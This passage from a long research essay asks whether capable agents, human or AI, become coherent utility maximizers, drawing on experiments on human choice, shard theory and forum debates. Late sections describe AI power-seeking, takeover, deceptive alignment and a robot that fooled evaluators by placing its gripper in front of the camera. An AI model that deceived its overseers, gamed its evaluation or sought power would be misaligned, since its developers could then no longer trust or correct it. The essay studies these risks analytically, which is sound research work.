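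The trick works only on someone who doesn't foresee their own change of mind. Someone who foresaw it would refuse the first exchange, or would pay up to about 2.1 on day zero for an irreversible version. If they can bind themselves this way, they will keep acting as their day-zero self wants, and an observer will see no conflict. People do this to a limited extent when they ask a friend to hold them to a plan. An agent that was better at predicting and binding itself could do it more often.

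Akrasia therefore supports the claim that a capable agent can lack strong coherence, because people are capable and their choices reverse. It gives much less support to the claim that such an agent will stay that way. According to the coherence argument, agents will have a reason to remove this kind of inconsistency, and people who put their alarm clocks out of reach of the bed evidently feel that reason. Stable incomplete preferences would be a better precedent for an advanced AI that stays conflicted, since an agent can have them without losing anything. Evidence that people have such preferences would have to come from other kinds of choices, such as those in the sweetening test.

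## Experiments on how consistently people choose

Psychologists and economists have tried to measure how often people are in conflict and how far their choices depart from those of a utility maximizer. Philosophers' accounts of akrasia usually start from one person on one occasion, like Sam and his bottle of wine, and such cases can't show either.

### How often desires conflict with goals

Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012), in *Everyday Temptations*, gave pocket computers to adults in and around Würzburg, Germany. The final sample was 205 people, mostly students, with an average age of about 25. For a week, the device beeped seven times a day at random times. Each time, participants reported whether they were feeling a desire or had felt one in the last half hour. If so, they rated how strong it was and how much it conflicted with their goals, and reported whether they had tried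 to resist it and whether they had acted on it.

Participants were feeling a desire at half of the prompts. They reported 7,827 desires in all, most often for food, sleep or drink. About 47% of these conflicted at least mildly with another goal, and 9% conflicted strongly. Participants resisted about two in five desires. They acted on 70% of the desires they didn't resist and 17% of those they resisted.

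The closest thing to akrasia in this study is acting on a desire while trying to resist it. Participants reported this at about 3% of prompts. If each prompt covers half an hour of a fourteen-hour day, that comes to a little under one lapse a day. This figure is rough because some participants may have given in after they reported, and others may have changed their minds about whether resisting was worthwhile, which wouldn't be akrasia.

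The participants also filled in a questionnaire about their general self-control. People with high scores were no better at resisting their desires, but they had weaker desires, fewer conflicts and less need to resist. A separate group of 69 people rated how problematic each kind of desire usually is, and by these ratings the high scorers' desires were slightly less problematic. Hofmann and colleagues infer that people with good self-control mostly avoid temptation. *Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel et al., 2026) still cites this result against the common view that self-controlled people are unusually disciplined at resisting temptation.

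If that is right, a person can become more consistent without merging their competing desires or finding a compromise between them. Someone who avoids the bakery still has the same desire for cake, but it rarely comes up. An observer who saw only their behaviour might think they had a single goal, until cake at the office brought the conflict back.

### Testing choices against every utility function at once

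A utility maximizer can have conflicting desires, because it too has to give up some things it wants in order to get others. To show that someone isn't maximizing a utility function, an experimenter needs a set of choices that no utility function fits. *Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2013) looked for such sets among 1,182 members of a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands.

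Each participant made 25 decisions online. In each one they divided a budget between two accounts, where a point might cost more in one account than in the other. The prices changed between decisions. At the end the computer picked one decision at random, then one of its two accounts with equal probability, and paid €0.25 for each point in that account.

Suppose that in decision A a participant can take 100 points in the first account, 50 in the second, or a mix in between. In decision B the maximums are swapped, to 50 in the first account and 100 in the second. The participant takes 20 points in the first account and 40 in the second in decision A, then 40 in the first and 20 in the second in decision B.

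| Points in the two accounts | Cost in decision A | Cost in decision B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 40 | The whole budget | 80% of the budget |
| 40 and 20 | 80% of the budget | The whole budget |

In decision A, the participant chose 20 and 40 when they could have had 40 and 20 with a fifth of the budget left over for more points. This reveals that they prefer 20 and 40 to 40 and 20. In decision B, they reveal the opposite preference. No utility function that ranks more points as better can fit both choices.

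The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, forbids contradictions of this kind, including those that run through a chain of decisions. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function of this sort fits it. The test requires no assumptions about what people ought to want or how much risk they ought to take.

Most people contradict themselves at least slightly over 25 decisions, so economists also need to measure how inconsistent they are. To calculate Afriat's index, they shrink all the budgets by the same proportion until the contradictions disappear. In the example, cutting both budgets by a fifth is enough, because buying the rejected bundle would then use up the whole budget. The participant therefore scores 0.8, and a perfectly consistent participant scores 1.

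The Dutch participants averaged 0.881, so their budgets would have to shrink by about 12% on average to make their choices consistent. An earlier laboratory study by some of the same researchers, with students and staff at Berkeley, found an average of 0.954 over 50 decisions, a stricter test. Within the Dutch sample, participants with the most education scored 2.6 percentage points higher than those with the least, and those with the highest incomes scored 3.3 points higher than those with the lowest. People over 65 scored about 5 points lower than people under 35. These differences are small next to the average shortfall of 12 points. Sex, age, education, income, occupation and household together accounted for only about 7% of the variation in scores.

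People can score high and still choose badly. Someone who puts every point into the first account, whatever it costs, is perfectly consistent and scores 1, even though both accounts are equally likely to pay. Choi and colleagues found 29 participants who almost always did something like this. To detect such choices, they added a mirror image of every decision to the data, with the accounts swapped, as if the participant had made that choice too. This lowered the average score to 0.733.

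### Are more successful people more coherent?

Choi and colleagues then compared these scores with household wealth, using the score of the household member who handled the finances. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more wealth. Their main estimate, 18%, comes from 517 households and controls for income, education, occupation, age and family structure. It barely changed when they also controlled for past income, willingness to take risks, conscientiousness or expected lifespan.

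Of the tests on people, this one comes closest to testing the forecast that more capable agents will be more coherent, and its result agrees with the forecast. But the result is a correlation with several possible explanations. Ability could make people both consistent and rich. People who take care over an online survey may also take care over their savings, although the result for conscientiousness counts somewhat against this. Or wealth may make people more consistent, since those with money to invest get more practice at weighing risks and returns. The link between consistency and wealth weakened somewhat when the researchers added scores from a three-question reasoning test to the analysis, which would make sense if a more general ability explained part of the link.

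Even if ability causes consistency in people, the slope within one population is weak evidence about systems far outside it. The index also measures only consistency within one set of 25 decisions, so a high score doesn't establish strong coherence. The woman with the alarm could score 1 in the evening, score 1 again at six with quite different choices, and still miss her run.

A low score is also hard to interpret. Choi and colleagues note that inconsistency can come from calculation mistakes, effort-saving rules of thumb, or something unobserved that changes a person's preferences between decisions. Only the last resembles internal conflict.

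### Circular preferences or changing ones

Economists have long argued over whether people's preferences are really circular, like those of Yudkowsky's pizza diner. The best-known claim that they are comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), which reported that people made circular choices consistently and predictably under certain conditions.

Tversky used five gambles in which a smaller prize came with a slightly better chance of winning. They ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40, in 2007 dollars. A person may ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and take the bigger prize each time, but take the better odds when choosing between the first and the last, where the difference is too large to ignore. Tversky used a preliminary session to pick eight people from 18 volunteers, and each of them chose 20 times between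 each pair. He counted someone as preferring a gamble if they took it more than half the time.

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober object to this way of counting. They describe a professor who meets a student three times a week and, given two possible meeting places, always picks the nearer one. On Mondays she teaches near place A, and the places rank from nearest to farthest as ABC. On Wednesdays she teaches near B and the ranking is BCA, and on Fridays she teaches near C and it is CAB. Over the term she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Under Tversky's rule, her preferences would count as circular, although she has a consistent ranking every day.

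A better test asks whether any mixture of rankings could have produced the choices. For any three options, the proportions must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The professor passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 70% of the time fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. If this person's choices came from transitive rankings, they would rank A above B and B above C together at least 80% of the time, and so would pick A over C at least that often.

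Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data. Six of the eight participants broke the inequality at least once, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using an updated version of Tversky's gambles and two new sets. Each student made 818 choices. One student failed the test on two of the three sets, and no other student failed on any.

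The dispute continues. *Risky decision making* (2016) lists several replications of Tversky's experiment that didn't find his pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found that many individuals' majority choices ran in circles, but so do the professor's. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, criticized the new test for assuming that a person draws a ranking afresh at random for each choice. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used both how long people take to choose and how often they choose each option to separate real preferences from noise. From two sets of data, they concluded that a substantial share of the violations came from truly circular preferences.

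This dispute has limited bearing on the argument about AI. Suppose Regenwetter and colleagues are right and people hold a sensible ranking at every moment. In their model the ranking still changes from one moment to the next, so no fixed utility function over the gambles fits it, and a trader could exploit the changes, as with a mind whose parts gain and lose influence. The professor has a reason to want different things at different times, because her position changes and she cares only about distance, but Tversky's participants had no comparable reason to want a different gamble an hour later.

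### Looking for missing preferences

Most of these experiments can't detect incomplete preferences, because participants have to pick something. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that people who have no preference may then choose almost at random and look inconsistent. Letting people leave the choice open helps only partly, because they may do so when they are indifferent, aren't paying attention, or like the idea of tossing a coin.

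An experiment can separate these using a box of red and black balls in unknown proportions. A participant can bet €10 on drawing red, or take a lottery with a known chance of €10. Someone with complete preferences has a switching point, say at 45%. They prefer the box if the lottery's chance is lower than that, prefer the lottery if it is higher, and can be indifferent only at exactly 45%. Someone who thinks the share of red could be anything from 40% to 60% may have no preference at 45%, 50% or 55%. Improving the lottery slightly doesn't settle their choice, as in the sweetening test.

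Cettolin and Riedl studied choices under this kind of uncertainty in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019). In their first experiment, about half of the participants made choices that are inconsistent with having complete preferences that also satisfy a standard condition called certainty independence. Under this condition, mixing the same sure prize into two options doesn't change which one a person prefers.

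This result alone left two explanations. The participants might have incomplete preferences, or they might have complete preferences and break only the second condition. A person who dislikes unknown odds can have a good reason to toss a coin, because if the coin decides whether they bet on red or on black, their chance of winning is exactly one half, whatever is in the box. Cettolin and Riedl designed a second experiment to distinguish people who want to randomize from people who lack a preference. About half of the participants behaved as a theory of incomplete preferences predicts. The theory resembles the one that Dubra and colleagues mention, in which a person hasn't settled on one set of probabilities.

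Cettolin and Riedl also ruled out choice mistakes, distorted views of probability, and what economists call intransitive indifference. The last is a serious alternative explanation, since someone may fail the sweetening test only because the improvement is too small to notice. A coffee drinker, for example, can't taste one extra grain of sugar and so is indifferent to each added grain, but would notice a hundred. The pattern persisted when the experimenters changed the prize on the uncertain option, and the theory correctly predicted how choices would respond.

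*Difficult Decisions*, another experiment on uncertainty, uses a method that sets limits on what a person could choose under very general kinds of complete preferences. A choice outside these limits indicates that the person can't rank the options. When participants' choices didn't fit expected utility, they usually fell outside these wider limits too. People who showed signs of incomplete preferences were also more likely to randomize on purpose, so treating all randomizing as a rival explanation may discard some real cases of incompleteness.

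In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, participants ranked lotteries, and the experimenters used the rankings to estimate their preferences. The experimenters then predicted what each participant would choose in questions the participant never saw, and paid them according to those predictions. This gave participants a reason to answer truthfully, since a made-up ranking could lead to a payment they didn't want. About 40% of participants reported that they couldn't rank some options, though they did so infrequently. They did so about as often when they knew the odds as when they didn't, and participants with precise beliefs did so too. This suggests that the gaps in their rankings come more from unsettled tastes than from unsettled beliefs.

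That difference affects whether the gaps would persist in a more capable agent. If people can't compare two options because they don't know the odds, better information will often let them compare the options, and an advanced AI might have much better information. But better information wouldn't help people who know exactly what both options offer and still can't say which they want. Most of Cettolin and Riedl's participants may belong to the first group, and at least some participants in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* belong to the second.

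### From small sums to a whole life

The stakes in these experiments are low. The best and worst of the updated Tversky gambles differ by about $2 in expected winnings, and no decision in the Dutch study could pay more than €25. One of AI Impacts' conditions for correcting an inconsistency is that the loss is large enough to be worth the attention, which may not be true here. People who choose inconsistently when little is at stake might take much more care when buying a house. The link with wealth is some evidence that the same habits matter when more is at stake, but only if consistency itself helps people build up savings, rather than something correlated with it.

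Lifelong conflicts also differ in kind from the choices in these experiments. Someone torn between a career and a family isn't comparing two amounts of money, and can't make the choice 20 times with distracting questions in between. Each year of work or raising children may also change what they want, so a later choice that seems to contradict an earlier one may not be a mistake. If people sometimes can't rank two simple cash lotteries, it would be surprising if they could always rank two lives. None of the experiments tested that, and the one that followed people in daily life lasted a week and dealt mainly with meals, sleep and other everyday wants.

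## The analogy from human minds to trained AI

Human internal conflict is evidence about AI only if AI systems acquire their motives in roughly the way people do. In 2022 the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory, under which they do. According to the theory, reinforcement builds many separate influences on decisions, called shards, and each is active mainly in situations like the ones that produced it. David Udell's overview *Shard Theory* (2022) applies this account to both people and AI models that learn by reinforcement. If the theory is right, a trained network could have internal conflicts for the same reason as the woman with the alarm.

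### How a contextual drive forms

The usual example of shard theory is a baby who enjoys juice. *Shard Theory: is it true for humans?* (2024) retells it before checking the theory against psychology. When the baby tastes juice, its brain produces a reward signal that strengthens whatever the brain was doing just beforehand, such as reaching for a juice pouch. The baby then reaches more readily the next time it sees one. Later it learns to move around looking for the pouch and to keep track of where it might be, because these also lead to juice. It ends up with a drive to get juice that is strong when juice is nearby or on its mind and weak the rest of the time.

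Drives for less tangible things form the same way. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Berkeley centre where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile and gets a reward signal. The thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke, become stronger and spread to similar situations. Turner and Pope doubt that genes could specify such a drive directly, because each brain learns the concepts involved for itself and stores them in its own way. Similarly, an engineer can't easily find a trained network's concept of a tree.

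Once a drive is active, it favours plans that the person believes will lead to juice, or to time with the friend. Several drives can be active at once, and Turner and Pope describe them as bidding for plans, much as Sotala's subsystems bid for actions. One reader noticed that neuroscientists describe the lamprey, a parasitic fish, in almost the same terms, with different regions of its brain bidding to flee, mate or build a nest.

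Reward shapes these drives without becoming their goal. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope called reward the chisel that shapes a system's values. He pointed out that people don't want brain surgery that would convince them everything is going well, even though it would raise the scores their brains assign to their situation.

The host, Daniel Filan, mentioned people who keep Oreos out of the house because they know they would eat them. Pope thinks this makes no sense for an expected utility maximizer. If eating an Oreo had one fixed value and fitness another, the person would weigh them once and have no reason to keep Oreos out of the house. The behavior makes sense if seeing an Oreo activates one drive and thinking about the future activates another, because the second drive can then lead the person to prevent the first from being activated. The theory gives the same explanation for why people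 put their alarm clocks out of reach of the bed.

Drives can also respond to thoughts. Pope describes one that activates when a person is thinking rudely and pushes their thoughts in a kinder direction. The Alignment Forum's page *Shard Theory* suggests that large networks could contain drives clever enough to negotiate with each other, which might also explain akrasia. Henden's doubts about planning parts apply here too.

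The theory is still imprecise. One reader asked how many neurons make up a drive and whether that number changes, and nobody had a mathematical definition to answer this. Pope declined to say whether the same drive can both suggest plans and judge them, because he saw no evidence either way. Another critic thought most of the true claims were already familiar from neuroscience and the new ones were confused. The 2024 check found that the theory's emphasis on context fits what psychologists know about conditioning, but that the theory doesn't address top-down influences, which may make learning in the brain less local.

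### How alike are brains and networks?

Pope's case for applying the theory to AI begins with how brains and language models learn. A brain spends much of its effort predicting its next sensory input, and a language model learns mostly by predicting text. In both, a smaller amount of reinforcement then directs what they have learned through prediction.

He also cites comparisons of activity in brains and language models. Researchers have recorded brain activity in people processing language, run the same text through a language model, and fitted a linear formula that predicts the brain activity from the model's. The formula predicts the recordings much better when the model is trained than when its settings are random. In some studies, its predictions were as accurate as the noise in the recordings allowed. This is good evidence that brains and models represent language in similar ways, but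 little evidence about whether they acquire motives in similar ways.

Pope also argues that noise affects learning in both brains and trained AI. Random disturbances make it hard for a learner to stay at settings where a small change would ruin its performance, so both should end up with settings that tolerate small changes. When Filan asked how anyone knows that the irregular activity in brains is noise, Pope replied that he had always heard it was but didn't know what observations supported this.

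Pope also thinks that what a system learns from matters more than its design. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to tell whether points on a plane fell inside a circle of radius 1. After training, small changes to the network's parameters mostly made the whole circle larger or smaller, and rarely changed the answer for just one point. Training had changed what the network could easily learn next, and Pope expects that learning does the same to brains.

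Filan objected that if data matter so much, people and language models should end up with different minds, because they learn from very different data. Pope answered that blind people have much the same values as sighted people, even though they lack much of the usual data and evolution is unlikely to have prepared the brain specially for blindness. People who have had only one brain hemisphere since soon after birth also behave much like everyone else. These cases show that human values survive large changes in input. But blind people still have human bodies, reward circuits and families, and a language model has none of these.

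Some of the evidence on networks also concerns parallel computation more than motives. Pope mentions that researchers can swap neighbouring layers in the middle of a language model without much damage, and that a model can have a sound concept of when one sentence implies another but base its answers on how many words the two share. He concludes that networks tend to contain many partly independent ways of doing a thing. But a network can have two ways to judge a sentence without having two goals, so researchers need to test directly whether networks have anything like conflicting drives.

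### What evolution produced, and a pill

DragonGod's 2023 argument against strong coherence extends shard theory from reinforcement to any process that finds capable systems by search. Such processes include evolution and gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks by repeated small adjustments. DragonGod argues that such a search keeps whatever computations did well in the past, and that these are contextual drives rather than a fixed goal.

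The main evidence comes from animals. Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. Fear helped animals survive, play helped them explore, and friendship helped them cooperate. But *Contra "Strong Coherence"* observes that people and other mammals seem to value these things for their own sake, not as ways of having descendants.

This shows that a search process can produce a creature with many goals, none of which is what the search selected for. It is weaker evidence that those goals change with context. Someone could value safety, play and company for their own sakes and still weigh them by one fixed formula, which would make them strongly coherent, with a utility function that has many terms. The better evidence for contextual drives is that the weights seem to change, as they do between night and morning for the woman with the alarm.

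People who accept shard theory also disagree about the analogy with evolution. Pope thinks human values departed from genetic fitness for reasons that don't seem relevant to deep learning. He instead compares training a network to learning within one lifetime.

DragonGod's companion post, *Is Strong Coherence Anti-Natural?* (2023), argues that an AI whose training produced contextual drives wouldn't want to replace them later with a utility function. DragonGod would emphatically refuse a pill that turned them into an expected utility maximizer. If a person's values are complicated, and leaving out even one part could ruin the rest, then becoming a maximizer of one fixed function would destroy most of what they care about. An AI with similar drives should refuse for the same reason.

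One commenter asked about a weaker pill that makes a person only slightly more coherent. DragonGod would refuse that too, but would take one that weakened a particular desire that gets in the way of things they care about more. The commenter replied that this pill would also make DragonGod more coherent, and asked where a long series of such choices would lead. This is a good reply, because a person who would never agree to become a maximizer might still remove one troublesome desire after another and end up much closer to being one.

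The answer also depends on which utility function the pill gives people. Most people would refuse one that counted only money. If someone could write one that preserved every trade-off people would endorse after long thought, they would have less reason to refuse it.

Pope put a similar question to several generations of OpenAI's language models. He offered them an imaginary button that would make them hate humans, and argued that a model that hated humans would be glad it had pressed it. An early model agreed to press it. A later one refused but gave the wrong reason, and GPT-4 correctly answered that the preferences it might have later were no reason to press the button now. These informal tests suggest that better reasoning makes a model warier of having its preferences replaced. But they recorded only what models wrote about a hypothetical case, so they don't show what a model would do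 if it could edit itself.

### Whether coherent parts win

The same commenter doubted that an agent would need to choose coherence. If some parts of a mind happen to work together while others interfere with each other, the parts that cooperate will achieve more, so a small group of them could gradually take over the rest. People already seem more coherent than other animals, and the commenter saw no reason for the trend to stop with humans.

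DragonGod replied that drives have no fixed weights. A group of drives that dominates in one situation may be weak in another, so even cooperating drives don't add up to a single utility function. The commenter answered that the system could still be flexible enough to support coherent goals. People, for example, seem to have a conscious process that can overrule their drives, and cats have less of this. The commenter admitted this was not a precise empirical argument.

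Drives that plan ahead may have an advantage. The woman's wish to run is active in the evening, when she can move her alarm clock across the room. Her wish to stay in bed is active at six in the morning and doesn't plan, so it never moves the clock back the night before. Over the years, the wish to run should win more and more of these contests. The pseudonymous AI writer 1a3orn objects that a mind's surroundings usually shape its development more than its present drives do. For example, a training environment might reward only quick results, or a social group might distrust anyone who pursues long-term plans without restraint.

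Selection can also favour coherence directly. *Agency and Coherence* describes simple hypothetical replicators with random reflexes for changing their surroundings. Some go round in circles, and others reach a particular situation by a wasteful route. A few never undo their own work, so they reach that situation more reliably. If the situation helps them reproduce, their reflexes spread without any replicator having to notice an inconsistency or decide to correct it.

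This counts against the claim that search processes don't produce coherence, but selection removes a conflict only if the conflict is a disadvantage in situations that actually occur. Two reflexes can survive indefinitely if they would contradict each other only in situations the replicators never meet. Likewise, an AI could be consistent on the tasks it practised in training and inconsistent elsewhere. DragonGod asked for experiments on which environments select for coherence and how strongly, and these would do more to settle the matter than further thought experiments.

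An agent that refuses the pill might still build a separate maximizer. One commenter on the companion post imagined people with changeable values living in many different worlds, with fixed-goal optimizers acting as laws of nature that avert catastrophes. But the commenter warned that competition in a disorganized society could push agents to build such optimizers even when it was a terrible idea. In a simpler version from the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, an AI with many conflicting heuristics can't work out which of its preferences are its real goals, so it builds its successor around the single aim of making the world safe for itself.

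### Drives that stop obstructing each other

Turner takes a position between lasting conflict among drives and their full merger. Suppose someone cares about dogs and diamonds, each through its own contextual drive. At work, the dog drive makes them daydream about dogs, so they do their job badly and end up with fewer dogs and diamonds than if they had concentrated. Turner expects such a person, given time and enough ability to change themselves, to settle on a way of deciding that avoids this loss.

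He thinks many minds of this kind will therefore settle into something like expected utility maximization, but he regards this as a mild claim. In his view, a utility function is a measuring stick that the agent makes for its own use. The agent's drives would lead it to reject any function whose foreseeable results conflicted with them, such as a universe filled with tiny shapes that technically counted as dogs and diamonds. The agent would also try to become consistent in the situations it expects to meet, without working out what to do in every strange one. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* quotes Turner as adding that the person would not suddenly acquire one utility function for all contexts. DragonGod similarly concludes that coherence works on our changeable values without replacing them.

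In a discussion with Turner, another commenter asked why the drives wouldn't go as far as adopting an explicit utility function, since that would guarantee they never clashed again, even in unforeseen situations, and would make it easier for the agent to merge with similar agents. The commenter also thought Turner was too confident about the result. The drives might not be very smart and could choose a bad function, or competition could force them to choose before they were ready. Even a function that suited the AI perfectly could be dangerous to people whose values it left out.

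Pope once believed that the drives would make every beneficial trade and insurance contract with each other, much as Wentworth and Lorell's argument about contracts suggests. He changed his mind because of the computation this would require. To weight each drive correctly, the mind would have to predict which situations it will meet and how strongly each drive will respond in each one. If twenty yes-or-no features of a situation affect the drives, there are already more than a million combinations. Bad predictions would also make the weights wrong. Pope therefore expects something more like negotiated coalitions than a single final goal.

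Another reason he doubts that maximizing would serve the drives well is that a drive may be a rough guide, which works on the thoughts a person actually has but fails when its output is maximized. Similarly, researchers can attach a small classifier to a language model, train it on 200 examples to recognize positive sentences, and use it to steer the model towards cheerful text. But if someone searched every possible sentence for the one with the highest score, they would probably find nonsense.

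Pope's argument about the computation a merger requires is strong against a complete merger but much weaker against Turner's partial one, because an agent doesn't need to consider a million situations to recognize that daydreaming at work leaves it with fewer dogs and diamonds. More computing power would let an AI resolve more conflicts, although a more capable AI would probably also meet more varied situations. On this view, greater capability first removes the conflicts that are common and harmful to the agent's goals, and may never remove the rare ones.

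Pope adds that finding a function that a network optimizes doesn't necessarily reveal the network's preferences. Researchers can sometimes replace a network with a program that minimizes an explicit "energy function" and gives exactly the same outputs. But that function is defined over the network's internal activity, not over states of the world, so an observer can learn no more about preferences from it than from the network's raw settings. Like Shah's construction, the energy function doesn't make the network strongly coherent.

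### What Sotala thinks carries over

In 2023 Sotala responded to an argument that any sufficiently complex mind will be too divided to pursue one goal, and that people can therefore worry less about a single AI taking over the world. He agreed that internal division is a real problem but thought much of it might be peculiar to humans.

Some human inconsistency seems to have social causes. If a group punishes people for a certain belief or trait, a member is better off hiding it in public and expressing it when nobody will object. The result looks like two parts in conflict. Whether an AI has a similar incentive depends on its training. Sotala thinks an AI trained for a single goal might have no such incentive, while one that grew up among other agents in a simulated society like ours might have almost as strong an incentive as a person. A chatbot trained to give an acceptable answer to every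 question could also learn inconsistency, because the acceptable answers may contradict each other.

People also vary widely in how unified they are. According to Sotala, trauma makes a person less unified, and therapy and some kinds of meditation can make them more so. Someone designing a mind could build in mechanisms that make it more unified.

A mind also has to decide how much priority to give each of its parts in each situation, and this difficulty should carry over to AI. The best priorities depend on the mind's surroundings. In people, hunger, fatigue and fear shift these priorities. A strong obsession may lead to a good career if its object is programming but ruin a life if it is something else. Sotala doubts that anyone could calculate the right priorities beforehand. Evolution found workable ones by trial and error, yet many people still achieve almost none of their goals. Developers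 could experiment in simulations, but this would help only to the extent that the simulations resemble the real world.

A mind may also be unable to correct its own bad priorities. Sotala imagines an AI that wants to take over the world and gives most of its priority to a subsystem that studies nanotechnology. The subsystem becomes absorbed in theoretical details with no further practical use. The other subsystems can't stop it unless they can change the priorities, but if they can, each has a reason to seize control and keep it. Minsky saw the same danger in letting one part of the mind switch off sleep.

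Sotala also doubts that any realistic mind could do without specialized parts. One hypothesis is that people make unfamiliar decisions slowly because different memories have to take turns using a few routes to the neurons that weigh the evidence. Computers have different limits, but no single processor can hold and use everything a capable mind knows, so it is more efficient for many parts to work in parallel. Someone suggested in reply that one central planner could hold all the goals and use the other parts as tools. Sotala accepted that a mind might rid its parts of outright contradictory goals. His point about processing therefore suggests that advanced AI will have specialized parts, but gives little reason to think those parts will have different goals.

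He concluded that the first superintelligent AI would probably be too badly aligned internally to do something as complex as taking over the world. He took little comfort from this, because he also thought that AI could become far more internally aligned than people can, and that with many developers building different systems, one of them would eventually succeed.

### Whether capability and coherence need different work

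1a3orn gives a reason to expect that a mind can become more capable without becoming more coherent. People who want to be more capable earn money, befriend powerful people and study useful subjects, while people who want to be more coherent take long walks to reflect on what they have really wanted over the years, try very different ways of living, or take psychedelic mushrooms. Capability is mostly knowledge of the world, but coherence requires a mind to understand and change itself. Any mind with limited resources has to divide them between the two, and some people spend their whole lives seeking inner unity and achieve little else.

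The argument also draws on how minds learn. Children and language models both pick up a large, disorganized set of habits before they can reflect on any of them. When they can later look for a single purpose behind those habits, there may not be one. 1a3orn doesn't think the comparison with people is conclusive and would abandon it if shown an argument that connected greater intelligence with greater coherence in real systems.

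A commenter objected that coherence is mostly about not getting in one's own way, and that a coherent person can want many different things, including enough leisure to avoid burning out. By that standard, the commenter thought, most highly effective people are coherent most of the time, especially when they pursue something definite such as making money. The commenter added that many people try to start a company and few succeed, and that the difference lies in the details of what they do. The commenter also considered taking mushrooms a poor example of seeking coherence.

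The two define coherence differently. 1a3orn means having no conflicting drives and acting for the same purposes at all times, which is close to strong coherence. The commenter means avoiding dominated strategies. An entrepreneur could satisfy the second definition without coming near the first. Choi and colleagues found a link between consistent choices and wealth, which fits the commenter's view but has other possible explanations. In another reply, a commenter argued that demanding tasks require coherence from whatever carries them out, even if minds don't tend towards it by themselves.

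The trade-off may also be weaker for AI than for people. A person has to examine themselves using the same brain and time they need for everything else. An AI's developers can do much of that work for it, with separate staff and computers.

### One species, and minds that people can copy

Billions of people provide a lot of evidence about human minds, but they are only one example of how a highly capable general mind can come about, because they share a basic brain structure, an evolutionary history and a need for food and sleep. If all of them are conflicted, the cause could be something every capable mind shares or something peculiar to humans. With only one example, it is also hard to test the objection that humans are only the first species past the threshold for civilization.

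The table sets out the likenesses and differences that bear most on the question.

| | People | Trained AI models | Effect on the analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main way of learning | Predicting the senses, with rewards throughout life | Predicting text and other data, with reinforcement on chosen tasks | Supports it |
| Source of rewards | Circuits that genes specify | Developers' choices | Weakens it, since developers can reward consistency |
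| Social pressure | Often rewards hiding what one wants | Depends on the training | Could go either way |
| Imitation | Mostly of people nearby | Of a vast range of writers | Gives AI an additional source of inconsistency |
| Specialized parts | Needed, because processing has limits | Probably needed too | Supports parts, but not conflict between them |
| Changing the mind | Slow and indirect | Retraining, editing and copying | Weakens it |

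The last difference is probably the largest. A developer can make many copies of a model, train each slightly differently, test them all and keep the most consistent one. Nobody can do this with a person. Evolution does something similar with populations, but each round takes a generation, and it selects for reproductive success rather than consistency.

Developers will use their ability to copy and edit AI systems only for the kinds of consistency they want. A company selling an assistant has good reason to remove conflicts that make the assistant abandon tasks or waste customers' money. It has much less reason to give the assistant a single goal that overrides every instruction. The ability to copy and edit AI is therefore a good reason to expect it to have fewer damaging conflicts than people, but a weaker reason to expect strong coherence.

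### Dangers that don't require a maximizer

An AI can be dangerous without a utility function. On DragonGod's account, people don't have one, yet some seek power, start wars and drive other species to extinction. Money, influence and continued existence help with most goals, so an agent with many changing goals still has reason to seek them. An AI that pursued a harmful goal imperfectly could still be a threat if it did so more competently than people. Internal conflict could also make a powerful system harder to predict, and someone who had seen it only in calm situations might not know which drives would be active in a crisis.

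Pope is nonetheless fairly optimistic. He thinks that if simple learning processes gave people their values, similar processes could give AI good ones. In his view, an AI wouldn't need to copy every human value, because the most important thing is that it wants to go on being good, which he expects to be fairly easy to learn. But he acknowledges on AXRP that shard theory can't rule out an evil AI, since some people are evil and the theory has to be true of them too.

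Filan worried that people make mistakes when they judge an AI's behaviour, so training might reward it for fooling them. This has already happened in a simple case, when a robot learned to place its gripper in front of the camera so that it seemed to be holding an object. Another critic argued that people learn to cooperate because they live among others who can punish them, and that a much more powerful being might not. A defender of the theory replied that developers have far more control over an AI, because they decide what to reinforce. That control helps only as far as developers can tell good behaviour from behaviour that merely looks good.

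Contextual drives do weaken some predictions. DragonGod argues that deceptive alignment, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals so that they won't change its own, requires an AI that protects one goal very consistently. An AI whose drives depend on context might let its real aims show in some situations, or not care enough about its future goals to protect them. But a drive to deceive could still do harm if it were active only when the developers were checking.

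## Observed behaviour: do trained models have drives that depend on context?

Shard theory predicts that training will leave an AI with several drives, each strong in some situations and weak in others. Researchers can test this by checking whether a model's behaviour changes with features of a situation that are irrelevant to its apparent goal. They can also look inside the model for separate causes of competing tendencies, and see whether they can change one without the other. Finally, they can compare what a model judges to be right with what it does, the same comparison that makes the woman with the alarm look akratic.

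All of this evidence needs careful interpretation. A feature of the context that looks irrelevant may give the model information about what its users want. Two internal causes of behaviour may serve the same goal. A model that acts against a judgment it gave elsewhere may not have made that judgment when it acted. Some differences between runs are random variation.

### A network that looked for cheese

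The clearest case of competing drives comes from a small network that moves through mazes. Its developers trained it to reach cheese that always lay in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so heading for the corner earned much the same reward as heading for the cheese. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined what the network had learned. Alex Turner, who had proposed shard theory with Quintin Pope, supervised the work.

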